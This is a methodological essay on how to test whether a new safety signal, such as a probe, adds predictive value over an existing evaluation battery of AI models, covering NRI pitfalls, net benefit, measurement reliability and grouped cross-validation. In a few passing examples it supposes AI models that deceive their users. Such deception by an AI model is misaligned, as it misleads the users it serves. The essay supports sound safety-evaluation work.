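Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, show why testing the coefficient and then the AUROC amounts to testing the same null hypothesis twice. Let risk(X) be the true probability of failure given the battery, risk(X, Y) the true probability given the battery and the signal, and ρ the overall failure rate. Then

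gain in R² = average of [risk(X, Y) − risk(X)]² / ρ(1 − ρ)

A square can't be negative, so the gain is zero only if the signal never changes the risk.

Ranking cases by their true risk gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate, so adding a signal can't lower the ROC curve anywhere. If the area under the curve (the AUROC) stays the same, so does the whole curve, which again means that the signal has not changed the risk.

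A signal can add information without changing a measure that uses a single threshold. Suppose the threshold is the average risk, 50%, and the signal splits cases with a 90% risk into some with 80% and others with 100%. The signal adds information, but no case crosses the threshold. For the same reason, a useful signal can leave the detection rate at one false-alarm rate unchanged. Pepe and colleagues list ten null hypotheses as equivalent, but the one about a measure with a single threshold at the average risk isn't equivalent to the others in general.

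Among tests of the shared null hypothesis, they prefer the coefficient test because it has the most power in large samples. With 100 cases and 900 controls, it detected a useful marker in 91% of their simulations, compared with 28% for DeLong's test and 80% for an AUROC test with its threshold corrected to give exactly 5% false positives. The likelihood ratio test has nearly the same power as the Wald test, and its statistic is twice the drop in total log loss when the signal is added to the regression. Log loss is therefore a natural choice for the test, even if a developer reports the gain in other units.

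The estimate is still necessary because a coefficient doesn't show how much predictions improve. Pepe and colleagues tested whether serum creatinine, a blood measurement, helped predict a narrowed kidney artery in 284 patients. Creatinine's p-value was below 0.001, and adding it raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. At a detection rate of 80%, the share of unaffected patients sent for an invasive procedure fell from 44% to 31%, which sounds far more important than a 0.04 gain in AUROC. But the 95% interval for that fall included zero, while the interval for the AUROC gain was 0.01 to 0.08.

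### The trouble with net reclassification

A later version of the NRI has no categories and counts every rise or fall in predicted risk, however small. If every prediction changes, this version equals twice the difference between the share of failures whose predicted risk rises and the share of non-failures whose predicted risk rises. Its maximum is 2.

An analyst can get a high index by exaggerating predictions. In the example with 10,000 interactions, changing the battery's predictions from 13% to 30% and from 0.2% to 0.1% raises predicted risk for 60% of failures and 2% of non-failures. This gives an index of 1.16, even though the new predictions are wrong and contain no new information. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, while the Brier score and log loss get worse. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* reports a simulation in which even the model that generated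 the data, the best possible model, could be "improved" without adding any measurements.

The index can also be negative when the signal is useful and the probabilities are perfectly accurate. Suppose half of all answers have a 10% risk of failure and half have a 90% risk. In the low-risk half, the signal raises the estimated risk to 11% for nine answers in ten and lowers it to 1% for the rest. In the high-risk half, it raises the estimate to 99% for one answer in ten and lowers it to 89% for the rest. The index is −1.2, because most of the small rises are among answers that don't fail. Pepe and colleagues include an index of zero in their list of equivalent hypotheses, so that part of their theorem doesn't hold in general either.

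Significance tests of the index are unreliable too. Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, simulated studies with four useless biomarkers. The index was significantly positive in 63.0% of the training datasets and in 18.8% to 34.4% of the test datasets. The likelihood ratio test was significant about 5% of the time. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, found that a useless marker is likely to give a positive index even on a large independent test set. They add that poorly fitting models can't produce large gains in the Brier score, net benefit or measures based on the ROC curve (detection rate plotted against false-alarm rate). *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, published in October 2026, still calls for reclassification results as evidence of clinical value.

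### Regularised and black-box models

The advice to test the coefficient assumes that the new signal has a single coefficient and that the regression is roughly right. A random forest has no coefficients, and a set of activations adds thousands to a regression. Ridge and lasso shrink the coefficients, which makes the usual standard errors invalid. Pepe and colleagues accept that the coefficient test may also be invalid if the baseline model is misspecified, and in that case they suggest comparing the performance of the models with and without the signal on separate test data.

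It still makes sense to test first and estimate the gain afterwards with these models, but the methods are different. The analyst can use a permutation test with the reduction in log loss or squared error as its statistic, or the projected covariance measure for a large set of activations. The analyst can then estimate the gain from out-of-fold predictions or new data.

The two results can conflict. Fitting a useless signal adds noise, so its expected gain on new data is slightly below zero. The shuffled analyses include the same penalty, so a signal can beat nearly all of them even when its own measured gain is zero or negative. This would suggest that the signal contains information but the sample is too small for the model to use it well. The significant test is then relevant to deciding whether to collect more data, but the measured gain matters more in deciding whether to deploy the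 fitted model.

### What the gain is worth

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008) points out that accuracy measures can't settle how high an AUROC is high enough, because the answer depends on the consequences of each kind of error. *Net benefit* includes these consequences. As *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) defines it,

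net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold, the lowest predicted probability at which someone would act. At a threshold of 2%, t / (1 − t) is 1/49, so catching one failure is worth 49 needless reviews.

For the 10,000 interactions:

- Battery alone: 0.0030 − 0.0200 / 49 = 0.0026
- Battery and signal: 0.0036 − 0.0200 / 49 = 0.0032

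The 0.0006 gain in net benefit is equivalent to catching six more failures per 10,000 interactions with no extra false alarms, which is what happened. Perfect predictions would have a net benefit of 0.005, the failure rate. Reviewing nothing has a net benefit of zero, and reviewing everything has a net benefit of −0.0153. If the signal had also caused 500 more false alarms, net benefit would have fallen by 0.0004, even though the NRI would still have been positive.

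This calculation leaves out the cost of running the signal. At a threshold of 2%, catching six failures is worth 6 × 49 = 294 needless reviews. If a review costs $2, the gain is worth $588 per 10,000 interactions, or just under 6 cents per interaction. A probe that costs a tenth of a cent per interaction would easily be worth running, while a second language model that costs 10 cents would not. If staff would act only at a 10% risk, catching six failures would be worth 54 reviews, and the signal could cost at most about 1 cent per interaction.

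General cut-offs for a useful gain can't reflect such differences. *A Systematic Review of Biomarkers and Risk of Incident Type 2 Diabetes* (2016), for example, classed a biomarker as potentially useful if it raised the C-statistic by at least 2% or had an NRI of at least 10%. Neither cut-off depends on what the biomarker costs or what doctors would do with the result.

### The smallest worthwhile gain

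For a single new signal, the likelihood ratio test reaches the 5% level once total log loss falls by 1.92, regardless of the number of interactions. Over 10,000 interactions, that is a drop in average log loss from 0.0233 to 0.0231, so a statistically significant gain can be very small.

Pepe and colleagues recommend that anyone who tests a performance measure should test whether the gain exceeds a minimum, not just zero. The ordinary coefficient test can't do this because no single coefficient value corresponds to a given gain in AUROC, as Heller, Seshan and colleagues explain in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve* (2017). They derive a confidence interval for the gain instead, and suggest accepting a smaller gain from a marker that is cheap and harmless. One of their examples is asking patients about recent weight loss, which costs almost nothing and raised the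 AUROC for high-risk pancreatic growths from 0.794 to 0.813.

Suppose the safety signal costs 2 cents per interaction to run. That is $200 per 10,000 interactions, the cost of 100 reviews. At the 2% threshold, 100 reviews are worth about two caught failures. The smallest worthwhile gain is therefore two more failures caught per 10,000 interactions.

Whether the six extra failures meet this threshold depends on how many failures each model caught that the other missed, as well as on the totals of 30 and 36. If the signal caught six new failures and missed none of the old ones, a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.03. If it caught ten new ones and missed four that the battery had caught, the p-value is 0.18. The table starts with the second case and assumes that the analyst fixed both models beforehand, that false alarms are equal for both, and that failures are unrelated.

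| Interactions | Newly caught | Newly missed | Gain per 10,000 (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 6.0 (−1.1 to 13.1) | Undecided |
| 100,000 | 12 | 10 | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.1) | Not worth running |
| 100,000 | 12 | 2 | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | Real gain, but not worth running |
| 100,000 | 80 | 20 | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | Worth running |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but only the second is evidence against using the signal. The first interval includes both a small loss and a gain six times the minimum, so dropping the signal could mean losing a large improvement. The second interval is entirely below two, so even its highest value wouldn't cover the running cost.

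Settling the first case would take more failures. If the signal really catches ten new failures and misses four old ones per 10,000 interactions, the developer would need about 32,000 interactions, with 160 failures, for even a 50% chance that the interval lies entirely above two per 10,000.

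## Can a redundant signal seem to add value because the baseline is noisy or weak?

More data narrows the interval around a gain but can't show where the gain comes from. A new signal can improve predictions on new cases and pass a permutation test even if it measures only what the battery already measures. This can happen when the battery's scores are noisy, when the battery leaves out useful information the developer already has, or when the analyst puts too little work into modelling the battery.

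### A noisy baseline

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the effect of noise with ice cream sales. More people drown in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both. In a simulation of 120 days, the correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49, and it disappeared once the regression included the recorded temperature. When they replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, a partial correlation of 0.33 remained. The ratings measured temperature imprecisely, so ice cream sales still added some information about it. This spurious relationship appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeats.

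The ratings had a *reliability* of 0.4. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait it measures rather than from random error. It is also the expected correlation between two equivalent versions of a test.

Suppose the outcome depends only on the trait that the battery measures. Let ρ be the correlation between that trait and the outcome, δ the correlation between that trait and whatever the new signal measures, and α₁ and α₂ the reliabilities of the battery and the signal. The covariance that determines the gain in R² is then

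r₂ − r₁·r₁₂ = ρ · δ · √α₂ · (1 − α₁)

This is zero if the battery is free of error. Otherwise, the signal gets undeserved credit in proportion to the battery's error, (1 − α₁). That credit doesn't depend on the number of rows, but the random error in the estimate shrinks as the sample grows. More data therefore makes the problem worse, because a test becomes more likely to detect the undeserved credit.

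Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5% level would wrongly indicate that the new measure captures something extra. Both measures have the same reliability in these calculations, and the second column gives the shared value of ρ and δ.

| Rows | ρ and δ | False positives at reliability 0.8 | False positives at reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 7% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
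| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

The error rate rises down the table even though the correlations get weaker. This error is therefore more likely in an evaluation with 30,000 interactions than in a comparison of 30 models. The rate usually peaks at a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7. It is lower when reliability is very low, because scores that are almost pure noise rarely predict anything.

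### One trait, two scores

Suppose a single trait, such as a tendency to deceive users, explains 25% of the variance in models' failure rates. An old evaluation and a new signal both measure only this trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, and their errors are unrelated. The old score alone has an R² of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.200. The two scores correlate at 0.8, so the formula for two predictors gives a combined R² of 0.222.

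This gain of 0.022 is real and would hold up on new cases, so a significant result from a permutation test would be correct. But the signal helps only because averaging two noisy measurements of one trait cancels some of the noise, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it detects a kind of deception the old evaluation misses.

Lengthening the old evaluation would do the same. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test made k times as long with equivalent questions:

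kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Doubling the number of questions in the old evaluation raises its reliability from 0.8 to 0.889, and 0.889 × 0.25 is again 0.222. If writing and running the extra questions costs less than developing the signal, the developer should lengthen the evaluation instead.

With other reliabilities, and ordinary regression tests at the 5% level, the same example gives approximately these results:

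| Reliability of each score | R² of old score | R² of both | Chance that the new score is significant with 53 rows | With 300 rows | With 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 34% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 22% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.238 | 0.244 | 10% | 34% | 81% |

Safety scores can be noisy enough for this problem to matter. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) examined four language-model judges' ratings of conversations. The intraclass correlations for the safety ratings, a measure of their reliability, ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. These estimates were very uncertain, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.70 for the lowest.

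### An incomplete baseline

A battery can also be weak because it leaves things out. A developer may include a dozen evaluations but omit prompt length, topic or a general capability score, even though it already has all three. Adding such information can remove most of a new signal's apparent gain, as it did with Kirin's logic questions.

Volkmann, De Bin and colleagues (2019), in *A plea for taking all available clinical information into account*, tested how much the choice of clinical baseline matters when adding gene measurements in breast cancer. Their first clinical model used only whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The next used a finer grading of the nodes and added tumour size and grade, and later models added oestrogen receptor status and then age. Each time, they fixed the clinical model as an offset, used boosting or the lasso to add genes, and checked the predictions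 on separate patients.

In one dataset, with 310 patients for training and 198 for validation, genes clearly improved predictions when the model had no clinical information or only the first variable. The improvement faded as the clinical model grew. From the second model onwards, boosting on the full training set didn't select a single gene. In the other dataset, of 1,039 patients, genes added little to any of the models. (The second dataset had no information on tumour grade.)

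This doesn't quite prove that the genes were redundant. In the first dataset, genes alone gave the highest C-index, and the models with the most clinical information did worse. Adding age seems to have caused overfitting. Adding scores to a baseline therefore doesn't always strengthen it, and an analyst should check each version of the baseline on held-out data.

Volkmann and colleagues also complain that researchers put much more effort into modelling new data than old. The same could easily happen with a probe if engineers spend weeks trying layers and training methods, then compare the result with a default regression on the battery. A poor model of the battery can by itself create an apparent gain, as the lasso did in the permutation-test simulations.

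*Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (Herrmann, Probst and colleagues, 2020) compared methods on 18 types of cancer. Each dataset had between 5 and 11 clinical variables and at least 80,000 molecular ones. A plain regression on the clinical variables had an average C-index of 0.618, and the best of 11 methods that also used the molecular data reached 0.620. For six cancers, the clinical model did at least as well as all 11 methods on at least one of the two performance measures, but it won on both only for stomach cancer.

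One boosting method had an average C-index of 0.552 when it treated clinical variables like any other column, and 0.618 when it gave them priority. Anyone who took the first version as the baseline could report a gain of 0.066 just by using the clinical variables properly.

But a weak baseline doesn't explain every gain. For low-grade glioma, a brain tumour, the best method raised the C-index from 0.652 to 0.749, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. Choosing the best of 11 methods after seeing the results exaggerates such gains, but probably not by enough to explain this one.

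The advice to include everything available also has limits. Wissel, Janakarajan and colleagues (2025), whose later benchmark *SurvBoard* covers 28 cancer datasets, warn against using treatments as predictors. Doctors may decide against radiotherapy for a patient who has little time left, so whether a patient received it partly reflects the prognosis. Similarly, the number of extra safeguards on an AI model may reflect failures that its developer has already seen. Including such a count would make the battery look stronger than it was when the developer had to decide.

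Adding more data can also make predictions worse. Most of the models Wissel and colleagues tested did not perform best with every data type. Li, Herold and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of five molecular data types and found that one or two types were enough for most cancers (*Does combining numerous data types in multi-omics data improve or hinder performance*, 2024).

### Noise in the new signal

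Noise in the new signal, by contrast, usually hides part of what the signal adds. One source of this noise is rounding, which slightly changes a language model's activations when the hardware processes a different number of inputs together or stores numbers with more or fewer digits. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models to classify film reviews and spam messages, then checked whether each probe's classifications stayed the same when these settings changed.

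Probes that read the end of the prompt changed only 0.076% of their verdicts, compared with 2.8% for probes that read the 20th generated word or word fragment. Nearly all of the latter changes came from cases where rounding had led the model to write different text. In those cases, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the text appeared to be the same.

Accuracy at the 20th position changed by about 0.3 percentage points, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0005. The probes' scores correlated at 0.961 between runs. If 0.961 is their reliability, a signal unrelated to the battery would lose about 4% of its gain in R², and one that correlates at 0.7 with the battery would lose about 7%. So this kind of noise should rarely hide a useful probe. Khatri's two tasks were fairly easy, though, and probes that make finer distinctions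 could be less stable.

In these tasks, the right verdict depended only on the prompt. If the outcome is whether the answer was safe, the right verdict may also depend on which answer the model gave. An analyst should therefore read the activations from the run that produced the graded answer, or feed that exact text back through the model.

Retraining a probe may change its score more than rounding does, but Khatri couldn't check this because each probe was trained only once. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained one type of probe with five random seeds and tested it on a different kind of task. The probe's score, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.10 with one dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three.

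### What repeated runs can fix

The simplest remedy for noise is to run each evaluation several times and average the results. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured the gap between a safety score based on fewer than ten runs and the ten-run average. For the safer models, the typical gap on a 100-point scale fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine.

The second figure makes averaging look too accurate because the nine runs were among the ten. With that overlap, even independent runs would produce a gap of 0.9. The gap of 8.3 for one run implies that the ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from the score that unlimited runs would give, which is still much better than one run. If models' true scores varied as much as repeated runs of one model do, reliability would be 0.5 for one run and 0.91 for the average of ten.

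Rerunning an evaluation removes only part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation in a model's answers to the same question from the variation due to which questions the evaluation contains. Repeated runs average away the first kind, which is usually the larger one when two models are compared on the same questions. Reducing the second kind requires more questions.

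The wording and layout of an evaluation can matter too. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and estimated the payment at which each model would be indifferent. For Claude Opus 5, this value had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeated runs. Presenting the 11 possible payments together instead of separately changed it by 1.46 tokens. Rerunning one layout would never reveal that. The other three current models hardly varied in either test, so a single reliability figure may not suit every model. (The text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but the numbers are measures of spread, so it was the least stable.)

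### Correcting for unreliability

If an analyst has reliability estimates, a quick check is to divide the correlation between the two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the example with one trait, this gives 0.8 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 1, so the two scores measure the same thing. If the analyst mistakenly used 0.9 for both reliabilities, the result would be 0.89, and the signal would seem to measure something the baseline doesn't.

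*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this correction and notes that it assumes independent errors and becomes less certain when reliability is low. If the same language model grades both evaluations, its mistakes will probably affect both scores, and the correction will treat some of that shared error as a shared trait. The result also depends on whether the reliabilities are for the whole test or half of it. One correlation of 0.328 rose to 0.62 when corrected with half-test reliabilities, but would have risen only to 0.48 with Spearman–Brown values for the whole test.

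Reliability can be hard to estimate even with hundreds of rows. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) split human ratings of AI's performance in 237 occupations into random halves, whose averages correlated at only 0.049. The reported interval, 0.010 to 0.087, corresponds to a reliability between 0.02 and 0.16 for the full set of ratings. Even a perfect predictor would then have a correlation with these ratings of only 0.14 to 0.40.

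A score can be reliable without measuring the right thing. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' answers to questionnaires about their own behaviour had reliabilities above 0.92 but didn't match what the models did. Making such a questionnaire longer would not help to predict failures.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend *structural equation modelling*, which estimates the underlying traits and their measurement error together and tests whether each trait predicts the outcome. They tried it on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Ordinary regression suggested that the two questionnaires' extraversion scores, for example, each contributed separately to predicting many behaviours, but the structural model showed almost no such cases.

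The method normally needs several measures of each trait. With only one, the analyst has to assume a reliability and see how the conclusion changes over a range of values. For agreeableness, both questionnaires helped predict drug use only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, but the estimates were 0.73 and 0.79.

This method also needs a lot of data. In one simulation, the new measure had a true partial correlation of 0.2 with the outcome and overlapped heavily with the old one. Detecting this correlation 80% of the time took about 200 rows if the old measure was perfectly reliable, 400 if its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 if it was 0.4. A table of 53 models is far too small. A developer that only wants better predictions can skip the method, because the system it deploys will use the noisy scores anyway.

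### Spending the same on the battery

For such a developer, the most useful comparison is between adding the new signal and spending the same budget on more questions or runs for the old battery. The analyst measures the battery alone, with the signal, and with the extra questions or runs. The battery should also get as many tuning attempts and as flexible a model as the signal did.

In the example with one trait, suppose the signal costs a tenth as much as the old evaluation. Spending the same money on the old evaluation would make it 10% longer and raise its R² from 0.200 to 0.204. Adding the signal would raise R² to 0.222, so the signal is the better purchase even though it measures nothing new. If the signal costs twice as much as the old evaluation, the same money would triple the evaluation's length and raise R² to 0.231, so lengthening the evaluation would be the better purchase.

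These figures assume the extra questions are as good as the old ones and that their errors are independent. Rewordings of existing questions would add less. With only 53 models, the developer couldn't distinguish an R² of 0.204 from one of 0.222 and might have to rely on reliability estimates and the Spearman–Brown formula instead.

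## What changes when the sample is small and its members are related?

Most of the calculations so far have treated the rows of a table as independent, which is rarely true when the rows are AI models. A developer's 24 models might consist of six base models and three fine-tuned versions of each, and if one model deceives its users, others from the same base are more likely to do so too. The table then holds less information than a table of 24 unrelated models, and both cross-validation and permutation tests need changes.

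### Where the dependence comes from

Rows form a *group* when they share something that affects the outcome. In safety evaluations this can be:

- a base model, or a training run that produced several checkpoints (saved copies of the model)
- training data, including text that another model wrote
- a grader, whose mistakes affect every answer it marks
- a scenario template, from which somebody made many prompts
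- a single prompt run several times, or a single agent's task, in which every step gives a monitor another chance of a false alarm

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random picks, and 42% across 349 models on another, compared with 13%. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer attracts unrelated models too. But on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither.

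Models from different developers can still be related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An analyst who groups models by developer would treat these two as unrelated, so it's worth checking for models with nearly identical answers before grouping them.

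Repeated runs can be almost as redundant. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 safety prompts, running each prompt three times per model at the least random setting. The average failure rate was 14.4%. If each run had failed independently at that rate, 63% of the prompt–model pairs would have had no failures in three runs, but 82% had none. Differences between the models explain little of the gap. The worst model failed in 32% of its runs. If those runs had been independent, about a third of its prompts would have had no failures, but about two-thirds had none. A few prompts failed repeatedly, and two runs of the same prompt would need a correlation of about 0.8 to produce the overall figures.

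Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, found a similar concentration across models. They gave 200 radiology questions to 34 models from seven families and labelled the wrong answers that could lead to serious harm. Without reference material, the models chose such an answer 12% of the time on average, but on 15 questions, more than half of the models did.

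They also tested every model under six conditions, such as with and without retrieved articles. The condition explained 43% of the variance in accuracy, 45% in high-risk errors and 38% in confident high-risk errors, while model family explained only 9%, 8% and 17%. Because conditions account for so much of the total, the family figures understate how much family matters under any one condition. If the variance involving conditions is left out, family accounts for about 18%, 16% and 31% of the rest. However, dividing 34 unrelated models into seven arbitrary groups could account for up to 6/33, or 18%, by chance, so only the 31% for confident high-risk errors is good evidence that models in a family fail alike. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and closer relatives, such as successive checkpoints, are probably more alike.

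### What 24 related models are worth

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two rows from the same group. With m rows in every group, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent rows by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family. The 1 accounts for a model's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ accounts for its covariance with its m − 1 relatives. For 24 models in six families of four, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 24 models carry about as much information as 24/2.5 = 9.6 independent ones.

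This is also the right figure for a signal that has the same value throughout a family, such as a score for the base model's training data. The loss is smaller if the signal varies among siblings. For a regression coefficient, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)·ρₑ·ρₛ, where ρₑ is the intraclass correlation of the battery's errors and ρₛ is that of the signal. With ρₑ = 0.5:

| How the signal varies | ρₛ | Design effect | Equivalent independent models |
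|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for the whole family | 1 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Siblings partly alike | 0.5 | 1.75 | 13.7 |
| Siblings no more alike than strangers | 0 | 1 | 24 |

Dependence between members of the same family matters in the battery's errors rather than in the raw outcomes, because a battery that already predicts which families are unsafe accounts for much of that dependence.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an example. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 for a small model on maths problems from the same template, and a typical value of 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. At 0.74, a hundred problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent problems. The formula assumes that the groups come from a large pool. When a sample used a large share of the available templates or repositories,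 Qiu had to correct for this to predict the spread of scores accurately.

Testing each model on more prompts reduces measurement noise but not the variation between models. Suppose true failure rates vary between models with a variance of 1, and testing each model on 100 prompts adds noise with a variance of 0.25. Using 1,000 prompts reduces the total variance of the measured rates from 1.25 to 1.025. Even with unlimited prompts it would be 1, so only adding models can further reduce the error of an average across models. Adding problems to each template has a similar limit. With ρ = 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

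Repeating cross-validation with new random divisions doesn't add models either. It averages out the variation caused by how the rows are divided, but every repeat uses the same 24 rows. If J fold results each have variance v and any two have correlation c, their average has variance v[c + (1 − c)/J], which can't fall below cv. With c = 0.2 and 100 repeats of five folds, the variance is about 0.2v. An analyst who treats the 500 results as independent would calculate 0.002v, making the standard error ten times too small. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) uses a Bayesian version of the t-test that allows for this correlation.

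### How many models a test needs

Suppose the battery has an R² of 0.40 and the signal really raises it to 0.45. The usual effect size for such a test is the gain divided by the variance still unexplained:

f² = (0.45 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.091

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of a significant result when n·f² is about (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85, where n is the number of independent models. That gives n = 86, which rises to about 89 because the error variance has to be estimated.

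The chance of detecting this gain is about 30% with 24 independent models, and at most 15% with the equivalent of 9.6. If the signal has one value per family, the developer would need about 86 × 2.5 = 215 models, in 54 families of four, and that many unrelated families probably don't exist.

A small sample also exaggerates the gains it detects. With 24 independent models, if the existing battery has an R² of 0.40 in the sample, a new signal must raise it by at least 0.10 to reach significance. A signal with a true gain of 0.05 therefore reaches significance only if its gain in the sample happens to be at least twice as large. This is one reason a correlation can disappear in a larger panel.

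### Keeping groups together in cross-validation

Random folds put some members of a family in the training rows and others in the test fold, so a regression can score well by using family membership. For example, a signal might identify a model's family and contain no other information. If the analyst leaves out one model at a time, a flexible regression can predict each model's failure rate from the average of its three siblings. With ρ = 0.5, that average has a variance of (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3 = 0.67 and a covariance of 0.5 with the missing model. The out-of-fold R² can therefore reach 0.5²/0.67 = 0.375, even though the signal would not help predict the failure rate of a model from a new family.

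Medical researchers have the same problem when they record each patient several times. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* explains that a complex predictor can learn to recognise the patient instead of the illness. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) treats it as a warning sign when results are much better with random folds than with grouped ones, or when the features can predict which group a row belongs to.

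The effect on probes ranges from enormous to negligible:

- In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes had AUROCs close to 1 on control data designed to be uninformative. Short or formulaic answers could produce identical activations, and random folds put copies on both sides.
- *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical rows with opposite labels. Random division gave an accuracy of 24% at one layer, far worse than guessing, because each test row resembled a training row with the wrong label. Keeping pairs together gave 56%.
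- *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a problem in one fold, and the AUROC for detecting errors changed by no more than 0.003 in any of five models.
- In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of test cases shared a rule with the training data. Removing them left the overall AUROC at about 0.96, but in one subject area it fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Few cases remained there, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

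Since an analyst can't tell beforehand which of these will happen, grouped folds are the safer default.

Grouped folds also change what the result means. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the test data should be related to the training data in the same way as the cases people will meet in practice. A developer that plans to use the signal on the next fine-tuned version of a familiar base model can leave out one version at a time. The fingerprint's R² of 0.375 would then be real, because the developer will know the siblings' failure rates. A column recording each model's family would serve the same purpose, so it belongs in the baseline battery. A developer that plans to use the signal on a new base model has to leave out whole families. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*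 (2026), on models of how small drones fly, likewise says that a random split of the data can be valid but may not measure performance on a new flight.

When both the family and the scenario will be new, the analyst has to remove from the training data every row that shares a family or a scenario with the test fold. With six families and five sets of scenarios, there are 30 test folds, and each regression trains on 5/6 × 4/5, or two-thirds, of the rows.

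The inner loop also has to keep families together. Otherwise it will tend to choose a penalty that helps the regression identify members of the same family. With one of six families set aside, only five remain for tuning, so the choice of penalty will be noisy. Grouped folds also can't stop a regression from learning patterns that identify particular families, and only show how badly it then performs on a new family.

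### Shuffling related rows

A free shuffle moves residuals between families and so destroys the resemblance between siblings. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated families of twins and other siblings to see when this matters. Free shuffling gave too many false positives when relatives resembled each other in both the errors and the predictor under test. When relatives were alike in only one, and the errors had a symmetric distribution, the false positive rate was correct. This matches the formula above, in which the design effect is 1 if either correlation is zero.

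They then looked for links between body size and brain structure in about 500 people, many of them siblings. A few small regions showed significant results when they shuffled the data freely, but none remained significant when the shuffling preserved family structure.

An analyst can restrict the shuffle in two main ways, and the choice depends on where the signal varies. If it varies among siblings, the analyst can shuffle the residuals within each family. Every family keeps its own average, so this tests whether the signal helps tell siblings apart. With six families of four, there are 24⁶ (about 191 million) possible shuffles.

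Shuffling residuals within families can't test a signal that has only one value per family. Swapping the residuals of two models in the same family leaves the sum of signal times residual unchanged, so all 191 million shuffles give the same sum as the real data and the p-value is 1. More generally, this kind of shuffle can't detect a signal that separates safe families from unsafe ones but doesn't rank the models within them.

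To test for differences between families, the analyst has to shuffle whole families. Winkler and colleagues point out that this requires families of equal size, with their members in a consistent order. Six families can be ordered in 720 ways. If both siblings and whole families are exchangeable, the analyst can combine shuffling within families with shuffling whole families.

The same reasoning applies when the rows are answers and the groups are scenarios. Shuffling among rewordings of one scenario tests whether the signal can identify the wording that makes the model fail, while moving whole scenarios tests whether it can identify the dangerous scenarios.

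### The smallest possible p-value

If families differ in size, the analyst can flip signs instead of exchanging positions. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) describes how to do this for data with few groups. The analyst calculates one estimate per group and then flips the signs of those estimates, as Williams and colleagues did for their nine categories.

A new safety signal can be tested using the products of residuals from the generalised covariance measure. The analyst adds up these products within each family, giving one total per family regardless of how many models it has, then flips the signs of the totals in different arrangements and recalculates their sum each time. The p-value is the share of arrangements whose sum is at least as large as the observed sum. The test assumes that, if the signal adds nothing, each family's total is equally likely to be positive or negative.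 It is only approximate because all the families share the same fitted battery.

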